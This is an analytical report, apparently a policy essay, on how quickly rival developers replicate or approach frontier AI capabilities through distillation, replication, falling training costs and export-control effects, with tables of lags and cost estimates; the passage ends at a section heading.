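Rivals often learn first that a capability is possible and worth having. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, looked at GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, and eight similar models. Google and its sister company DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build something like GPT-3, but they hadn't realised how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve as they get bigger. Publicity about GPT-3 sped up development of the later models more than any other factor, including donated computing time and free training software. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published, others would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

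Engineers can learn methods from published papers and study working examples in open-weight models. Many Chinese developers began by building on Meta's Llama models and their architecture, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). These developers now build on each other's releases. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thinks this open sharing helps good methods become standard faster in China than in Silicon Valley.

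American researchers share too, but privately. Lambert says it is accepted practice for them to discuss their models' latest technical secrets with friends after work. Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs, though not mainly to the companies that are behind. Epoch AI notes that researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but also from poorly equipped universities to the richest developers. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

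Outsiders can also study a model's behaviour to infer how it was built. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that benchmark results, outputs and response times can reveal part of a model's architecture. Some ideas are obvious to anyone who uses the model. Users of OpenAI's o1 in 2024 could see that it reasoned for a long time before answering, and that this improved its answers to hard problems. But a trick that makes training more efficient may leave no trace in the finished model's answers.

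### Where the time goes

A rival that decides to copy a capability has to find a method that works, gather chips and data, train a base model and then post-train it. These steps can overlap, and a company can skip any whose results it already has.

Meta's OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, came out 23 months after the original. The project took about 78 days and a core team of 11 people, so most of the delay came before it started. OPT's final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with an estimated $12 million for GPT-3's, largely because Meta had newer chips by then.

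Compute was the main expense in building models like GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. Collecting GPT-3's raw training text cost only about $660,000. Skilled people can save a lot of compute, though, by wasting less on failed runs. In 2022, four people with two years' experience between them could probably have replicated GPT-3 with about $10 million for compute, but only the top three to seven AI developers could have done it with $2 million.

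Post-training can be quick once a company knows what to do. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to turn its base model into R1, equivalent to about six days on 1,000 chips. R1 appeared four months after o1, so DeepSeek probably spent much more of that time finishing the base model and finding a working recipe than running the recipe. A company without a base model would have to train one first. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative figure for this training, and the leader would pull further ahead in that time.

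### The record since 2020

Times in the table run from when the original model or its results became public. OpenAI made GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, Anthropic made the two Claude models, and DeepMind made AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Compute is measured in arithmetic operations.

| Original | Follower | Delay | What the follower knew | What it had to work out | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
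| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months | The published design and results | Engineering for a run of this size | GPT-3: 3 × 10²³; Gopher: over 10²³ |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | The same, plus two years of public tools | How to keep a very large run going | Final runs cost $12 million and $1.7 million |
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | RoseTTAFold, by academics, July 2021 | About 7 months | A rough outline of the architecture | The detailed architecture, loss functions and training methods | 3 × 10²¹ and 1.4 × 10²¹ |
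| GPT-4, March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | What the model could do, but not its design | Architecture, data and settings at this scale | 2 × 10²⁵ and about 4 × 10²⁵ |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months | That long reasoning and reinforcement learning worked | How to set up the rewards and training | 4 × 10²⁵ (a speculative estimate) and 4 × 10²⁴ |
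| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Under a month | Test results | Probably nothing that OpenAI hadn't already begun | Not published |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 4 months | What Claude models could do, and many of their outputs | Unpublished training methods | Not published |

Some of these matches are closer than others. On a standard measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 and AlphaFold 2 scored 90. R1 trailed o1 by 12 points on a set of benchmarks compiled by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1 came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in hacking tests on three simulated networks, reported in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but the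 match may not extend to other skills.

Counting from the public announcement also makes the leader's advantage look smaller than it was. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, so OpenAI had the model about 23 months before Meta had an equivalent. According to Buck, an AI safety researcher who often talks to staff at the leading companies, the technique behind o1 existed inside OpenAI by November 2023 (*How useful is the information you get*), which would put DeepSeek about 14 months behind. But followers delay their announcements too. DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher for an estimated nine months.

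RoseTTAFold is probably the clearest example of a poorer group replicating a result through its own research. Outsiders couldn't query AlphaFold 2, so the academics couldn't train on its outputs and had to rebuild it from an outline. DeepMind published the details only on the day the academics' own paper appeared. Recent Chinese models are much harder to interpret because their developers may have combined replication with distillation. Buck thinks distillation makes these developers' own methods look closer to the frontier than they are.

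### Rivals with and without the same resources

GPT-5.5 is an example of competition between evenly matched developers. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Later that month, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks.

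OpenAI must already have been developing similar abilities when Anthropic made its announcement, because it could not have started then and finished a model in under a month. Stealing the Mythos weights would therefore have saved it very little time. Anthropic did keep some lead. In one round of AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three.

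Replication can also be very fast when a comparable rival starts from an announcement. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1-style reasoning within about two weeks of hearing about o1. If this is true, Anthropic presumably had a suitable base model and spare chips, and needed little more than the idea. More compute doesn't guarantee speed, however. Meta used about twice as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B as OpenAI had for GPT-4, but released it 16 months after GPT-4.

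Groups with little money may not be able to replicate a model at all. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model comparable to GPT-3 built in the two years after it involved an AI company with at least $10 million. Universities and governments took part only as partners of such companies. By contrast, once Meta and others had shared the weights of similar models, hundreds or thousands of people had the skills and equipment to run one. Generating 150 million words in a day with BLOOM, one of those models, cost about $240 in chip rental.

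Moonshot and DeepSeek are in between, with strong researchers and far more money than any university, but much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. Clark (2026) found in *Import AI 465* that K3 roughly kept up with the best American models on general benchmarks but was brittle in places. Three months later, K3.1 Pro matched June's best closed model on AISI's newer networks. The two tests used different networks, so they don't show exactly how much Moonshot improved.

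### Can copying ideas make up for a tenth of the compute?

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that copied ideas can't make up for such a gap. Richer companies can copy too, especially when poorer ones publish their models, so shared innovations leave the compute gap unchanged. Some innovations even help more at larger scale, including the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models.

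Epoch AI's best evidence is how companies divide their spending. A rival that could learn what works from the leaders should be able to skip most experiments and put its compute into final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked this using the spending that MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) had to disclose when they went public. They estimated the cost of each final run from the operations it used and the price of renting chips. The last two columns are calculated from their percentages.

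| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments, generating training data and models that the company never released. Both Chinese companies clearly had to do more than copy a leader's method. Zhipu divided its money much as OpenAI did. MiniMax spent a larger share on final training runs, as one would expect of a company that was copying, but over half of the difference comes from its video models. Denain and Wu call the evidence on catching up inconclusive.

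The amounts spent, unlike the percentages, suggest that copying OpenAI probably saved MiniMax and Zhipu a lot of experimenting, though they still had more to do than they could afford to do quickly. OpenAI spent about 40 times as much as MiniMax, and about 24 times as much as Zhipu, on everything except final runs. Part of the difference is that smaller models need smaller experiments, and neither Chinese company had matched OpenAI's best model of the time. But it's hard to see how they could have stayed within a year or so of OpenAI on these budgets if following it had saved them nothing.

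A tenfold gap in compute may also mean a shorter delay than it sounds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the growth in training compute for frontier models at about fivefold a year. With their threefold rate of algorithmic progress, that is worth a fifteenfold increase in compute each year. Suppose a rival knows all the leader's methods and its compute grows just as fast, but it always has a tenth as much. Then its delay in years is

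log 10 / log 15 = 0.85

or about ten months. If distillation reduces the compute it needs by a factor of four, the remaining gap is 2.5-fold and the delay is log 2.5 / log 15, or about four months. Real rivals don't learn every method at once, so they should take longer than this. They may also do better on the particular skills they concentrate on.

This helps explain how Epoch AI can be right about compute while Moonshot is only months behind. The poorer company never catches up, but it reaches each level of capability a fairly constant time after the leader. In February 2026, Lambert was surprised by how closely open models followed those of companies with vastly more resources. He suggested a similar explanation, that performance rises only with the logarithm of compute.

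R1 is a weaker counterexample than it first seems. DeepSeek used about a tenth of o1's estimated compute, but most of the compute in both estimates went into the base models, so the difference is weak evidence that DeepSeek needed little compute to reproduce the new reasoning method. Epoch AI also treats reasoning models as a possible exception, since few inventions save nearly as much compute. That invention came from OpenAI, which had plenty of chips.

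### What export controls change

The United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Ideas still spread, but the restrictions make them slower and more expensive to test and use. By the same calculation, if the controls widened the compute gap from tenfold to thirtyfold, the delay would eventually grow from about ten months to fifteen.

Chinese developers have responded by making their models more efficient. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many adopted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a small part of the model to process each token. DeepSeek's version was particularly effective. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (September 2026) reported that some analysts credited efficiency as well as distillation for the companies' progress. However, once Chinese companies publish their methods, American developers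 can use them too, and American developers have more chips.

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 in December 2026 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). He also said that redesigning the model and the hardware setup had increased M4's efficiency 55-fold in two months. If he was still dissatisfied after an improvement that large, chips must still matter a great deal.

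ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, so the company is unusually exposed to the licensing rule that has covered rented American chips since November. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors.

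Epoch AI thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It was less sure about later years, because Chinese companies might smuggle or rent more chips and Chinese factories might learn to make better ones. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may actually be widening.

### How long a secret lasts

An algorithmic secret loses its value when rivals learn it, discover it themselves or find something better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this can take from weeks to years. Few known secrets lasted very long. OpenAI kept its reasoning method secret for about ten months before releasing o1, and competitors then reproduced it within months. In 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Buck reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already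 knew them, so at least three companies had kept the same secret.

Buck also guessed that, for someone trying to make AI safer, a job inside a leading company would be about as informative as seeing everything that well-connected outsiders will know in two and a half months. Company staff gave a similar median answer. The estimate doesn't directly measure how long training methods stay secret, because much of what Buck wanted to know was about safety work and how the companies behave.

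These examples probably understate how long secrets last. Researchers can measure how long a method stayed secret only after it becomes known outside the company, so the list omits any method that one company is still hiding after years.

The idea behind reasoning models is to let the model write at length before answering and reward it when the answer is correct. Anyone who hears this can remember it without copying a file, and the company can't make them forget it. Weights can stay on a few guarded machines, but many researchers and engineers need to know a training method to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to guard. They cite the transformer's core mechanism as a valuable idea that someone could leak in a phone call.

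A rival that knows the main idea still has to choose the problems, write the software that checks answers, find settings that keep training stable and discover which promising variations fail. These details fill thousands of lines of code and many pages of notes, so they are harder to pass on in conversation. Even developers that publish their weights often keep their mix of training data secret. This may be why MiniMax and Zhipu still use so much of their compute on experiments, even though the main ideas are public.

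A rival that learns both the idea behind a method and its details can use them in every model it trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give it only one model. But it needs chips, data and engineers to do so. A criminal group without these would find the weights far more useful, unless it could sell the method to someone better equipped.

People disagree about how much the best secrets matter. The essay series Situational Awareness predicted that within a few years they would matter more than having 10 or 100 times as many chips. If so, one leak could eliminate a leader's whole advantage in compute. Epoch AI thinks ideas that powerful are rare. So far, the spread of reasoning models fits Epoch's view better. Poorer companies copied a major breakthrough within months but still didn't overtake the companies with the most compute.

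Secrets could become more valuable and last longer if AI systems take over more of the research. Buck points out that a company whose models made its research much faster might feel less pressure to release them. Outsiders would then have no product to study and might not know there was anything to copy.

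## The falling cost of reaching a given capability

A company that can neither distil a model nor afford to replicate it can still wait until an equally capable model is cheaper to train. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year. The leading companies spend what they save through efficiency, and much more, on larger training runs.

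### When a smaller budget is enough

Suppose a developer spends C₀ on the training run that first reaches some capability. A run that reaches the same capability t years later costs roughly

Cost = C₀ · 2^(−t/h) · g^(−t)

Here h is the number of years it takes for the compute needed to halve, and g is the factor by which computing power per dollar grows each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates h at about eight months. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, so g is 1.49. But performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

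With these values, the compute needed falls 2.8-fold a year and the cost falls 4.2-fold. A capability that cost $100 million to train would cost $24 million a year later and under $6 million after two years. The wait until 1/k of the original budget is enough is

t = log k / (log 2 / h + log g)

A lab with $10 million, a tenth of the leader's budget, must wait 2.30 / (1.04 + 0.40) = 1.6 years, or about 19 months, to reach the same capability. A lab with $1 million, a hundredth of the budget, waits 38 months, because each tenfold reduction in budget adds the same delay. If frontier costs keep growing at Epoch's rate, the leader will be spending about $740 million on a training run when the first lab reaches the capability, and $5.5 billion when the second does.

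These waits apply only if the smaller lab's budget never grows. The ten-month delay calculated earlier for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is shorter because that rival's compute grew fivefold a year. The formula gives only the date when the lab could afford the final training run. The lab would still have to learn the methods, pay for experiments and complete the run.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

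The halving time is the least certain number in the formula. Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predicted two standard collections of text. They fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods. They estimated a halving time of eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Larger runs contributed more to the improvement over those years than better methods did.

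This approach assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, its lead author, called that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that correcting it could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as one-ninth.

A simpler method is to choose a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the compute requirement fell. This needs fewer assumptions, but there are usually only a handful of models from which to estimate the trend. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone gives an implausible rate of fivefold a month, or 244-million-fold a year.

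### Gains that appear only at large scale

The rate that Ho and colleagues found implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions produced it. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Their effects also overlapped, so the model's actual advantage over the older design was 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

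Next, they trained the two designs at a range of sizes. The older one, the LSTM, was standard before the transformer appeared in 2017. At one level of accuracy the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, but at a higher level only 1/29. Extending the trend to the size of training runs in 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. The Chinchilla scaling laws multiply that by 3.7, and smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. For small models, the gain over the whole period was less than 100-fold.

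So a cheap model has benefited much less from a decade of research than an expensive one. The past rate may also be a poor guide to the future, because a lab that already uses transformers can't repeat the gain from switching to them. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger transformers that use the mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but only because their advantage over LSTMs increases with size. They stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout.

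The evidence for all this comes from very small models, with at most 29 million weights, and the researchers had to extrapolate a long way to reach 2023's training runs. They also didn't experiment with training data or post-training, and a lot of recent progress may have come from both.

### Faster estimates for catching up

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) covers only capabilities that some model had already reached. Followers may cut the compute needed for these faster than leaders improve, because they know the goal is achievable and can learn from an existing model. Scher used the simpler method for 2023 to 2025, with scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks.

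The results ranged from about twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted towards the scores Scher trusted most was nearly 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200. As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer model was better and had used about a tenth of the compute, a rate of about 40-fold a year.

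One commenter objected that the estimate started from unusually inefficient models, such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher reran the analysis without those two, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim that the two models were driving the results. The commenter's other doubts are harder to dismiss. Developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and newer models reason for longer, so some of the saving in training is offset by a higher cost of use. Even so, the commenter forecast that the compute needed to reach one DeepSeek model's score would fall about 13-fold in a year, and Scher forecast 20-fold.

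*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, puts the rate at about sixfold a year using its main statistical method. Its direct comparisons between models range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but it treats them as unreliable. Scher replied that the main method also rests on little data, because its estimate of how capability rises with compute is based on just 12 Llama models.

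In February 2026, Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Two more recent papers give lower figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) relies on older measurements of about 2.7-fold a year for pre-training and 3.2-fold for running models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured 1.57-fold a year in their own small experiments.

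The table puts each estimate into the formula, with chips improving by 49% a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with a tenth of the budget | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small pre-training runs | 1.57-fold | 33 months | 65 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, pre-training | 2.1-fold | 24 months | 48 months |
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training | 2.8-fold | 19 months | 38 months |
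| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 13 months | 25 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| Scher, overall view | 20-fold | 8 months | 16 months |
| Scher, highest average | 60-fold | 6 months | 12 months |

The estimates vary more than the waits they imply. A 60-fold rate is almost 30 times the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found, but it shortens the wait only to a quarter. The lower estimates mostly leave out post-training and distillation, which the higher ones partly include. A rival that can learn from existing models should probably expect a rate closer to the middle of the table than the top.

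### What distillation and better data do to the measured rate

Researchers normally count only a model's own training run when they record how much compute it used. A distilled model therefore looks very efficient, because the count leaves out the compute someone else used to train its teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. On a graph of compute against time, that looks like a thirtyfold improvement in methods, even though nobody had found a way to train the teacher with less compute.

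Scher kept distilled models in the data because followers will normally have existing models to learn from. That makes sense for predicting when a capability will become cheap, but it means the measured rate depends partly on access to teacher models, and better defences against distillation could slow it. Adding a separate saving for distillation to one of the faster rates could also count that saving twice.

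Better data also reduces the compute a model needs, but developers may pay a lot for it, and a count of arithmetic operations leaves that spending out. Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Some data closely resembles the tasks in popular benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than a model's usefulness.

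Ho suspects that data explains most of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At a tenfold gain per year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their designs don't seem different enough to account for that.

Patel and Han combined published training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. For training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest methods to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Making both changes gave a gain of about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied. Their test consisted of fairly easy questions, and they warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity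 to learn from mediocre text as well.

### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. Willison (2026) quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate of what that cost:

32 chips × 168 hours × $8 = $43,008

In January 2026, Karpathy beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after training for 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The training cost $73, at about $24 an hour for all eight chips. The cost of reaching GPT-2's score had fallen 589-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

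Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) takes the 2019 figure, which isn't OpenAI's, from a Reddit thread and a page describing the model. But an error in that figure would change the yearly rate only slightly. If the original run had cost twice as much, the cost would have fallen 2.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

GPT-2 still costs more to train than the 4.2-fold rate in the worked example predicts (less than $2), even though Karpathy and others worked hard to make training it cheaper. This is probably because GPT-2 is small and was already a transformer, so it missed the gains that come with scale. Removing chip improvements of 49% a year from the actual fall in cost leaves about 1.7-fold a year from methods and data, close to what Patel and Han measured at a similarly small scale. The comparison is rough because the chip figure only covers the years since 2023.

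### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gave a total training cost of $5.576 million for the model that later became the base for R1. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
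| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek says its total for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments. The total also excludes salaries and the price of buying the cluster of 2,048 chips. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1 is additional, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, so the final runs for both models together cost just under $6 million. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that outside estimates for V3 range from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

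If final training runs took between 12% and 23% of DeepSeek's research compute, as they did at Zhipu and MiniMax, developing V3 took about $25 million to $45 million of compute.

The $5.6 million is still useful for comparing final training runs. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and came out 21 months before V3. With the eight-month halving time, the formula predicts a cost of about $6.3 million for matching GPT-4 by V3's release. DeepSeek's cost was therefore roughly in line with the existing trend, and somewhat better than it because V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4.

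### The cost of running a capability

Someone who can download a model pays only to run it, not to train it. Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other benchmarks and scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, though the fastest falls were so recent that it was unclear whether they would last.

Price per token can mislead because newer models often write far more tokens. In Scher's comparison of two Qwen models, the newer one was much smaller and had a similar price per token, but it cost more to use because its answers were much longer. The price of reaching a given benchmark score is a better guide, and *The Price of Progress* estimates that it falls five- to tenfold a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, the paper attributes about threefold of that to better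 algorithms. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models has risen roughly 3- to 18-fold a year as they do more reasoning.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on problems that both could solve. DeepSeek charged 23% less for output tokens but more than twice as much for new input. Its model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it, so a buyer can't tell from the price list which model will do a particular job for less.

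Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that running costs may not keep falling this fast, because there may be a size below which a model can't work well as a general agent, however good the model it was distilled from. Part of the measured fall may also come from relying on benchmarks, which overstate how capable distilled models are.

For some harmful uses, the cost is already so low that further falls hardly matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 experiment with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. Researchers gave the model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A criminal group could easily afford to run such a model, even though training one would cost millions.

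### Frontier performance at home

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on one index of general ability in December 2024, and a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 in July 2025.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, from May 2026, tracks a more expensive machine, Apple's top MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The memory limit didn't change between May 2024 and May 2026, but the score of the best open-weight model that fit on it rose from 10 to 47 on a newer version of the same index. The model that scored 47, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion weights, and a volunteer had compressed it to 81 gigabytes. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and compresses to only 15 gigabytes, so it would fit on a 32-gigabyte gaming card.

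These scores come from the full-size versions, and compression typically lowers a small model's score by one to three points. A score of 47 also doesn't mean that a model is 4.7 times as intelligent as one that scores 10, although the article implies this by comparing the rise with Moore's law. The scores show that local models kept improving quickly after Epoch's study, but not whether the 6-to-12-month lag has shortened, since the best closed models also improved over the same period.

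### Who benefits from cheaper training

Greater compute efficiency helps the leading developer as well as those behind it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability, from a performance effect, in which each developer can build a better model for the same money.

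Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run, a follower spends $10 million, and a year's progress cuts the cost of training a model of a given capability to a quarter. The follower can now match existing models that cost $40 million to train, while the leader can build a model more capable than any that exists, which would have cost $4 billion a year earlier.

The split may be less even than this. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, new designs help the developers with the most compute more than small ones, which strengthens the performance effect. Improvements in data may do the opposite, since Patel and Han suspect that careful selection helps small models most, and distillation mainly helps followers.

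The richest developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, so everyone else gets some warning before it spreads. How long the warning lasts depends on how quickly the compute needed for that capability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A thousandfold fall would take more than six years at the low rate and 20 months at the high rate. Governments that want to monitor large training runs would have to keep lowering the size at which monitoring starts, and eventually the runs would fit on clusters too small for anyone to notice. If a single gaming card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling access to compute would probably stop working altogether.

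## How many months rivals trail the frontier

Distillation, replication and falling costs all act at once, so nobody can add up their separate effects to predict when a rival will catch up. Researchers instead measure the combined result by counting the months since a closed model first matched the score of the rival's current best model. For open-weight models in 2026, estimates range from two to ten months, largely because researchers use different tests.

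### Turning scores into months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, no better open-weight model had come out, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model, measuring it only on release days underestimates it.

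Neither figure is a forecast. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 on 3 December, and no open-weight model had matched it.

A tiny difference in score can change the lag by months, because new frontier models arrive at intervals. Epoch AI (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, from April 2026, a score of 150.16 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first closed model to score higher seems to have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which makes the lag five months. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.00. If Qwen had scored 0.2 points less, GPT-5 would have counted as a match and the lag would have been more than eight months. The margin of error on Qwen's score is several points.

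Averages over many models are steadier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the leading open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months, or 7 points.

The gap in months doesn't quite match the gap in points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The rounding in the Qwen example probably explains part of the difference. A model that barely beats GPT-5 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored more than three points higher.

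### Treating models as exam candidates

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates from all the results how capable each model is and how hard each task is. The probability that model i solves task j is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), work out as e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability:

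Odds of A / odds of B = e^(θ_A − θ_B) = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400)

CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds are 10^1.15, or about 14, times as high. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance, and if DeepSeek's model has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 61% chance.

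Average scores on whole benchmarks usually differ by less than this, because there are some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that both nearly always fail, and only the tasks in between separate them.

CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's lag by finding an American model at about the same level, GPT-5, which was about eight months older. GPT-5.5 came out the day before DeepSeek V4, so the American frontier had improved its odds roughly fourteenfold in those eight months.

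### Objections to CAISI's method

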